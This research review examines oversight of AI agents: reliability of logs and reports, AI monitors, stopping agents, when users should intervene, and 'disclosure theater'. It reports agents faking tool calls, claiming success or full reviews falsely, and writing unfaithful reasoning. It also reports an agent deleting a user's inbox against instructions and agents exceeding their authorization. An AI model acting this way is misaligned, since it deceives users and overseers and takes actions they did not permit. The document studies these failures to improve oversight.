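Only the log would let her catch the mistake without visiting the publisher's site. But a trace usually mixes log entries with commentary, and she may not know which lines the software recorded.

Logs can also misrepresent what an agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, notes that a completed log entry doesn't prove that the work reached its intended state. For example, the publisher's site might have rejected the click. An agent with enough access can also tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least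 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### How much of the work reaches the summary

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The sessions, from the public SWE-chat collection, contain 355,942 logged actions. The researchers sorted planned, logged and reported steps into the same six types, such as running commands, reading and writing.

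On average, the final report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. A low figure was inevitable because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. But an AI model given only the report could reconstruct little of the log, scoring 0.20 out of 1. Reports were also barely less complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that the code needs correcting.

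Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. That isn't necessarily bad, since a plan may turn out to be wrong, and abandoning it didn't make later corrections more likely. What matters for oversight is whether the report then describes the plan or the work. The researchers measured this with two formulas:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

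LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, ignoring any steps in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it once and edits it twice. The plan and the actions share two of three steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the agent then reports reading, editing and testing, its report shares three steps with the plan and two with the actions, so its repair score is (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

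The median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan, but they favored it more as agents departed further from it (correlation 0.55). Both formulas use the same plan and log, which may account for part of the correlation, although adjusting for the length of the records hardly changed it. The six types are also coarse, so cancelling the newspaper and cancelling the puzzle app would look identical.

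The researchers also tried to count false claims. An AI model labeled 35.3% of claims unsupported, but its labels matched a human coder's on only 56% of a sample, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. Some individual cases are clear, such as a report that said "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by checking 435 reports from the same collection by hand. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The true share could be higher, because they couldn't check some claims against the surviving records.

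Yang and colleagues separately analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some real work. For example, one agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The test passed, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze the next time the user tried it. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtler ones.

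### Success claims after failed tasks

The most striking figures on false claims of success come from agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran one on 361 desktop tasks, and it fully completed 290. In 64 of the 71 failures (90%), the agent ended by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent could declare failure at any point, but it never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

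When this agent claimed success, it was right 267 times out of 331, or 80.7%. It completed 80.3% of all tasks, so a user who knew that rate would learn almost nothing more from the claim.

The agent's commentary was more informative. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that it was done. Phrases that suggest trouble or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Of the runs with such a phrase, 31% failed, compared with 7% of those without one. But failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave the agent more chances to write such a phrase.

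Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, though they tested only one agent thoroughly, on one set of tasks. They also built an alarm triggered by signs such as repetition and unusually long runs. When set to give false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs, it detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. On browser tasks it detected only 22%, because those failures were often quick and looked normal. An agent that confidently cancels the wrong subscription would probably look normal too.

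Other agents also overstate their work. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, running eight of the models in their makers' own coding products. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The table shows what it then told the user, for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
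|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably don't apply to simple tasks such as cancelling a subscription.

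Admissions of failure seem more believable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the records. A user with limited time should therefore spend it checking claims of success.

### Choices the agent never mentions

A report can be accurate and still omit a decision the user would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to see whether AI monitors can find such decisions. A monitor here is a model that reads the task and the evidence, then picks out what the user ought to check. The test has three parts, each with 100 examples:

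- SpecGAP removes requirements from a software project's description, 484 in total. The monitor has to notice what the code does that the description no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to the behavior of each project. The project's own tests still pass, but the code no longer does what its description promises.
- FeedbackTrace uses real SWE-chat sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision behind it.

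In one FeedbackTrace example, cleaning up after a session risked deleting data that the user had asked to keep.

The researchers tested eight models, with and without software that groups related evidence and links it to its source. On FeedbackTrace, the best score for identifying the right decision was 0.52 out of 1. The software improved this score for seven of the eight models, mostly by modest amounts. The models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so they might score higher with more reasoning.

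A decision is easier to find when the session is known to contain one. In a further test, three models received 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. The last column gives the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor on FeedbackTrace | Evidence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original record | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
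| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grouped | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Original record | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Grouped | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original record | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Grouped | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

With the original record, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm almost every time, so its 90% hit rate means very little. GLM-5.3 with grouped evidence did best, but if only one session in ten contained an important decision, just 27% of its alarms would be right.

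More complete records wouldn't have fixed the monitors' mistakes on FeedbackTrace. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of these three models with grouped evidence and found that the monitor had been given the relevant events every time. The monitors misjudged what mattered, much as people did in the trace studies.

A monitor can still be useful when it checks the records of what the agent did. In one case study, a coding agent reported that its check of an outside service had passed. All four parts had passed, but they used a saved response and never contacted the service. When the researchers added their review tools, the agent found this in the records and told the user that the live connection was still untested. The researchers ran each of their five case studies once with the tools and once without, so the results only illustrate what can happen.

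### Stated reasons and real causes

An agent's commentary also gives reasons, which are harder to verify than actions. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this text can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. It proposes testing a step by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer doesn't change, the step wasn't part of the cause.

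Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is truthful by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Cornish and Rogers's finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

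One reason for the mismatch is that a model can settle on an answer and then keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research on this, but notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may need written steps to work out the price of four aquarium visits but not to choose between two subscriptions, so its explanation of that choice could come after it has chosen. An agent might pick "Daily Access" because it was first on the page, then write that the name suggests a daily puzzle.

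Changing a model's input is a more reliable way to find the cause of its behavior than reading an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a function could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had caused the mistake. In models that show their reasoning, the researchers also found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict from the text.

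An agent's commentary is much better evidence of what it is about to do than of why. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), two models played simulated poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 1.4% of the time. But the decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning that preceded them. If these results carry over to browser agents, a user can usually believe "I'll click 'Confirm cancellation'", but should be more skeptical of the explanation before it.

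### Linking claims to the log

Software can catch many false claims by comparing them with the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report also state the conditions of each check and what remains untested. The plugin report could then have said that startup worked with a stand-in but nobody had tried the real program.

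Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker, which caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in a set of real reports. When it flagged a claim, it was right 91% of the time. The same AI model, when simply asked to look for such claims, caught 60% and was right 79% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' own labels. The researchers haven't tested whether the checker helps people make better decisions.

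For the subscriptions, the summary could show "I've cancelled your puzzle app" beside the publisher's confirmation, "Daily Access cancelled". The software would have to copy that text from the page, as with a permission prompt. The evidence must also be about what the agent is claiming. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version.

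Linking claims to evidence doesn't reveal what the agent left out. A report with four true, well-supported claims can still omit the one decision the user would have questioned. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 seldom claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Because the user had asked for every file, a checker could catch that omission by comparing the log with her request. Omissions are harder to catch this way when the request doesn't specify which option the user wants, as with "Cancel now" and "Cancel at renewal".

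The user also has to read the evidence. Even with links to screenshots, people in the second trace study missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

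## Whether people can step in once they see a problem

Suppose the user does look at the evidence, spots "Daily Access" while the agent is still working, and realizes the agent is making a mistake. She will keep her newspaper only if she can stop the agent before it confirms the cancellation.

### What a timely intervention needs

Stepping in successfully depends on four conditions.

- The user recognizes the moment as one that needs her judgment. The page with the "Confirm cancellation" button may look much like the pages before it.
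- She has enough time between seeing the problem and the agent's next action.
- The stop works, from whatever device she is holding.
- She can undo the action if she is too late, for example by resubscribing at the old price.

The last condition can make up for the other three, since a user who can reverse a mistake doesn't have to catch it immediately. If she can't reverse it, the other three must all be met before she clicks.

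Other lists of what oversight requires also separate seeing from controlling. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) requires a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint where the risk is high, an independent basis for judgment and a "stopping effect". A primer on the Social Science Research Council's website, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

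Agents can leave people little time to step in. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) relays a TechRadar report of a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who took ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost about 4,800 files.

### Watching an inbox empty

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, saw a problem in time but couldn't stop it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had managed a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

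The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue said it had lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Compaction shortens the record of a long session to fit within the model's limits. PC Gamer reported that she watched the agent "speedrun" deleting her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent, which stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

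Better visibility wouldn't have helped Yue, who could already see what was going wrong and knew more about agents than nearly any other user. Her commands to stop were apparently messages that worked only if the agent read and followed them, whereas killing the processes didn't depend on the agent. The rule requiring her approval had the same weakness, because it was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the software dropped it when shortening them. If the software itself had blocked every deletion until she approved it, losing the rule wouldn't have let the agent delete anything.

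This is one case, known mostly from Yue's own account, so it can't show how often stop commands fail. But some autonomous products in the survey of 30 agents have no documented way to stop them.

Yue's problem was also unusually obvious. SmarterArticles describes a benchmark built around situations that tempt agents to go beyond what the user has authorized. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, and slightly more often when nothing obviously harmful followed (20.8%) than when something did (17.9%). In one of the cases behind the benchmark, an agent that was allowed to consult a developer forum posted a reply under the user's name that contained sensitive code. A user could easily mistake that for ordinary research, and deleting the post later wouldn't help if someone had already copied the code.

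### Preventing problems and correcting them

Giving users more control doesn't necessarily make them better at correcting an agent. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user, and some relied on a plan.

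The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected visible ones. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in didn't improve as much.

An invented example shows why the two effects need separate measurements:

problems that go through = problems that arise × (1 − share corrected)

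Suppose 40 problems arise in 100 tasks and users correct half of them, so 20 go through. Halving the number of problems would reduce this to 10, and so would raising the share corrected from 50% to 75%. In the first case, though, a user who encounters a problem is no more likely to fix it than before. The plan-based strategies seem closer to the first case, but this is less certain than it looks, because a strategy that prevents problems also leaves fewer from which to measure how often users correct them.

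Controls alone weren't enough. Participants' comments suggest that whether people stepped in also depended on whether a risky moment seemed to require judgment. No strategy was best on every rating. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, which varied with the context.

Experienced users already put some effort into preventing problems. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that the developers set controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards.

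### Approving a plan that looks right

People can improve a plan without being able to tell whether it is right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, and others had to accept it. In both cases, the agent then either ran automatically or paused at each step so that the user could approve, correct or replace its next action, which made four groups in total.

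The six tasks included paying off a $12,000 credit card debt and booking flights to Amsterdam. The agent's original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and the researchers compared their answers with a rating of the plan from 1 to 5:

calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise

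Someone who trusted all six original plans would therefore average 0.5. The researchers measured trust in the agent's execution similarly, based on whether the result was correct.

Involving users helped them repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but it didn't make their trust better calibrated at either stage. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement was also mentally demanding, made people less confident in their decisions, and worsened the plan on some tasks.

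These results are compatible, because a user can improve a plan by fixing one of its two flaws and still be wrong to trust it. The agent in this experiment used GPT-3.5. Current models write much better plans and should produce fewer flawed ones, but their flawed plans may be at least as plausible as GPT-3.5's.

Even a correct plan can fail when the agent carries it out. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, calls this problem the "goal-plan-execution gap", because errors can arise both when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. For example, the plan "Find the puzzle subscription and cancel it" is exactly what the user wants, but the agent mistakes "Daily Access" for the puzzle app when carrying it out.

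### Taking part in each step

Users could catch execution errors like that one by taking part while the agent works. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues built Pista, an agent that runs inside Microsoft Excel, for this purpose (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 2026). Pista begins with a list of requirements that the user can edit, then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause the user sees the formula and an explanation, and can ask a question, correct that step or continue.

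Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with an ordinary version of the agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| Average | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |

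People gave significantly fuller explanations of what Pista had done and felt more in control of it, but they completed about as much of the task with either agent. The difference in problems found is small, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The count also includes problems the tool flagged for the user, and it doesn't show how many there were to find.

Sabouri and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on participants' comments, that people caught errors that a later review would have missed. One participant described a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. Five others said the list of requirements exposed discrepancies they would have missed. Since that list appears before the agent starts, their comments are partly evidence for stating assumptions early rather than for pausing at every step. A direct test would show the same error to one group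 during the run and to another in the finished spreadsheet.

In a trial before Pista's main study, five of the eight participants hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. The researchers then added branching, which keeps the original version and builds a new one from the corrected step. Fifteen of the 16 people in the main study used it. People seem more willing to step in when they can undo their own corrections as well as the agent's mistakes.

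### When people take over from a web agent

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied when people choose to step in. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 recorded browsing sessions. Twenty people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own with an agent, which they could pause, take over from and hand control back to. On average, people performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own.

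The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they returned control.

| Pattern | How often people stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent finished alone |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The person usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Person and agent alternated |
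| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The person usually handed control back |

The four patterns are a useful description but not firm evidence of four types of user. The researchers set their method to produce four groups, so it would have produced four from any data, and with only 20 people, the groups are very small.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, to free a stuck agent, and to handle things it couldn't, such as captchas. Some took over to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Others discovered a preference only by watching, such as when they asked for toothpaste and didn't think to name a brand until the agent went for the wrong one.

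In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people and an agent working together completed 95% of tasks in case studies on five websites, with people performing only 15.2% of the steps. Ideally, an agent would identify the steps that need a person and ask for help only on those.

The CowCorpus researchers trained AI models to predict at which steps a user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The test left out hands-off users, who never intervened. The counts in this table were calculated from the published scores, and the last column is the sensitivity measure d′.

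| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 | Steps classified correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | – |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 1.0 |

Training clearly helped. The trained Gemma model was much better than the others at telling steps where users intervened from steps where they didn't, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions and classified exactly as many steps correctly as a rule of never asking. The paper's headline gain of 61.4 to 63.4% compares trained models with their untrained versions, which did far worse than that rule. The commercial models tested are now old, and newer ones might predict better.

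All these models have a more basic problem, which is that they learn when people do step in rather than when they should. If most users overlook "Daily Access" on a cancellation page, a model trained on their sessions will learn that the agent can safely continue.

Huq and colleagues also put their predictor into a working agent. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the version without the predictor. Only four of the 16 belonged to that earlier group, and the ratings don't show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

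### When a pause is worth the time

Even a well-timed pause costs the user some effort. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw a common pattern. People looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a formula for the time a user should expect to spend. If every step is alike and the user checks once, after n steps, it simplifies to:

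E(n) = c + Σₘ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m × d + (n − m + 1) × r + E(n − m + 1)]

The sum runs over every step m, from 1 to n, where the first error could be. The agent gets each step right with probability p, so it first goes wrong at step m with probability pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p). A check takes time c, inspecting one step during the search for the error takes d, and redoing one step takes r. The final term accounts for the user having to check the redone steps too. The formula leaves out the time it takes to explain the correction, which is roughly the same no matter when she checks.

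The next table applies the formula to an invented ten-step task. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20.

| When the user checks | Agent gets 95% of steps right | Agent gets 99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 86 seconds | 25 seconds |
| After step 5 and at the end | 64 seconds | 29 seconds |
| After every second step | 75 seconds | 55 seconds |
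| After every step | 118 seconds | 104 seconds |

With the less reliable agent, one check halfway saves time because it limits how much work the agent has to redo. With the more reliable agent, that check takes slightly more time than it saves. Checking every step is the slowest option in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks. The agent made mistakes based on real failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. People finished 13.54% faster with checks during the run than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checks during the run. The time saved would be smaller, or could disappear, with an agent that rarely made mistakes.

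The model also assumes that a user who checks always recognizes an error, which many people in the trace studies failed to do. It further assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet but not for a deleted inbox. When the user can't reverse an action, the potential loss matters more than the seconds she spends checking.

This gives a way to choose which actions to pause. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that steps that only read information may not need interruption, while steps that change something may require confirmation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It also recommends that designers set an explicit rule for each sensitive kind of action, such as transferring money, deleting data, changing permissions or messaging outsiders.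 Together with the evidence on repeated prompts, these recommendations suggest roughly the following.

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Reasonable involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a receipt or reading a page | Usually little to undo | None |
| Editing a file that has saved versions | The user restores an earlier version | A check at the end, or at a few points in long work |
| Drafting an email | The user deletes the draft | A check before sending |
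| Sending a message or posting publicly | Other people may already have read it | Confirmation of the exact text and recipient |
| Paying, deleting permanently or granting access | Reversal may be expensive or impossible | Confirmation of the exact item, which the software enforces |

Continuous participation makes sense mainly when the user is still working out what she wants, as with the toothpaste, or when an early decision shapes everything that follows. For most other work, pausing at every step takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. It also gets users into the habit of clicking through pauses, including the important one.

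In the subscription task, only the cancellation clearly deserves a pause. When the agent has a choice, it can also pick the option that is easier to reverse. If it mistakenly chose "Cancel at renewal" for the newspaper, the user would probably have until the renewal date to notice and undo it, even if she had been answering her email when the agent clicked.

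## When a display reassures without protecting

Suppose an agent pauses for approval before cancelling a subscription, but the prompt reads only "Allow the agent to click a button on this page?" The user can't tell that the agent has chosen to cancel her newspaper subscription, so she presses "Allow". She now feels that she has supervised the agent, and its maker has a record of her approval.

If such a prompt doesn't help users stop more mistakes, it is disclosure theater, meaning a display that makes users' oversight seem better, or shifts blame to them, without making their oversight more effective.

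### Theater, failure and deception

Whether a display is theater depends on what effects it has compared with the same product without the display. Unlike deliberate deception, theater doesn't depend on the maker's motives.

| | Effect compared with no display | Maker's intention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful display | Users catch more errors | Usually to help | A prompt that names "Daily Access" and leads more users to refuse |
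| Failed display | Nothing changes | Usually to help | A badge that nobody notices |
| Disclosure theater | Users feel safer or take more of the blame, but catch no more errors | Often to help | A prompt that mentions only "a button" |
| Deliberate deception | Depends on whether users believe it | To mislead | A "safety check passed" badge on a product with no safety check |

A deceptive badge can also reassure users without protecting them, if they believe it. A failed display wastes some screen space but leaves people as careful as before.

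Comparing a display with no display matters because a display that reveals some mistakes can still leave users worse off if it reassures them into skipping a better check. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a summary, 30% of users open their newspaper account after the agent finishes, and 90% of those who look there notice the mistake, so users catch 27% of mistakes. With a cheerful summary, only 10% open the account, and 5% of those who would otherwise miss the mistake notice it in the summary, which lowers the total caught to about 14%.

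### Security theater and mandated disclosure

The term adapts "security theater", which the security expert Bruce Schneier coined. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defined it as security designed primarily to make people feel more secure. His example was an electronic ankle bracelet that sets off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of a maternity ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, and Schneier thought hospitals used the bracelets mainly to reassure mothers. He added that the bracelets could help a hospital in court, where a weeping mother might sway a jury more than abduction statistics would.

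His later, stricter definition, which Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes, covers measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. Disclosure theater follows this definition because a maker's purpose is hard to prove, and a well-meant display can do the same damage as a cynical one.

Schneier thinks a little security theater can be useful when people feel less safe than they are, because it can bring their feelings closer to the actual risk. That defense could apply to someone so nervous that she stops an agent from opening a receipt. It doesn't apply to the programmers who missed hidden defects and were mostly confident in the code, since more reassurance would have made them more overconfident.

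People may also stay reassured after the real risk has grown. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on one of Schneier's talks, describes an audience member raising this objection. An agent's maker could create this problem by releasing an update that lets the agent do more while the screen looks the same.

The other source of the idea is a critique of laws that require disclosure, such as those covering loan terms and medical consent. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred of these laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. The chain of premises about an agent's display has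 the same weakness.

Their more original argument is that a useless disclosure can do harm. It distracts from more important information. It lets lawmakers feel they have dealt with a problem, so they don't look for a better solution. And it can weaken a consumer's legal position. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often partly because the company hid it. If the company handed over the required form and the customer signed it, the term doesn't count as hidden, even if nobody could have been expected to understand it.

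In a summary of the later book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". That goes further than the evidence in the original paper, which states that simple information can work. When Los Angeles County put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, the grades seemed to influence customers, and restaurants became cleaner.

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their criticism but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and recommends testing which disclosures work. The evidence on agents' displays supports him because the displays differ so much. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were criticizing standard information written in advance for everyone. Their criticism applies to a fixed notice that "agents can make mistakes" but not to a prompt that names the user's own subscription.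 The notice is therefore much more likely to reassure users without protecting them.

### Four hard cases

Far more people heeded Chrome's redesigned security warning, although they hardly understood it better, which makes it a useful test of the definition of theater. The warning isn't theater if it stops people from visiting dangerous sites. Bubb distinguishes disclosures that inform careful decisions from those that influence people through quick, intuitive reactions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main criticism applies only to the first kind, since a warning can influence someone who learns nothing from it. But an agent's maker could use the same methods to make "Allow" the easy choice. Because users can't judge the advice for themselves, a display like this is justified only if it reduces harm without too many false alarms.

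A software log that no user reads is harder to classify. It doesn't help the user stop the agent, so showing it to her could give false reassurance if the maker presents it as protection. But keeping the log can still be useful. If she asks the publisher to restore her old newspaper price, she could use it to prove that the agent clicked the wrong button. Investigators could also use many such logs to find out how often the agent makes this mistake. In these cases, effective oversight comes later from someone other than the user, so the log has to be kept until that person needs it.

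The same log could be used against her. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could check the time stamps of human decisions for signs of inattention. A record showing that she approved the cancellation in one second might be evidence of a badly designed prompt, or the maker might use it to argue that she was careless. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know what was on her screen and how many prompts she had already answered.

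Some displays protect people who never look at them. If a few users read the agent's trace and notice that the agent always assumes they live outside the state, their complaints could lead the maker to fix the problem for everyone. The restaurant grades worked partly this way, by changing what restaurants did. A trace does more than reassure if complaints about it lead to a fix, but such complaints, like app reviews, can't help with one-off mistakes.

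Information that only a minority reads can benefit only that minority. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of a contract from the cable company Comcast that told customers they had 30 days to opt out of mandatory arbitration. Only sophisticated customers were likely to opt out, but every customer's price included the cost of their possible lawsuits. Similarly, if an agent's setting for blocking purchases were deep in its menus and only experts used it, everyone else would be as exposed to unwanted purchases as before.

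The last case is a prompt whose main effect is to make the user liable. It can be theater even if she feels no safer. She might dread pressing "Allow" but do it because the task can't continue otherwise, and then find that the maker treats her click as consent. Whether a court would agree depends on the contract and local law, but her click could affect a refund or a dispute with her employer before any case reached court.

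A prompt that shifts responsibility to the user can still protect her. If it shows the subscription's name and price, gives her time to think and lets her refuse without losing her other work, it should help her catch the mistake. It is then fair to hold her partly responsible for approving the subscription. The shift is a problem when the prompt makes her responsible without giving her a practical way to check the subscription and refuse it.

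### How a human overseer can legitimize an unsafe system

A display that reassures without protecting does more damage when an institution relies on it to decide whether a system is safe to use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Many of them allow a government to use a risky algorithm as long as a person reviews its decisions. Green argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably, so the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

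Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a program that never changes a sentence, and one that is supposed to improve sentences has to change some of them. When it does, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about errors and bias.

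Blame moved in the way he describes after Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made mistakes, but he hadn't chosen the system.

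In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after studying well-known accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, and the nearest human operator absorbs the blame. That person may have had little control over what happened.

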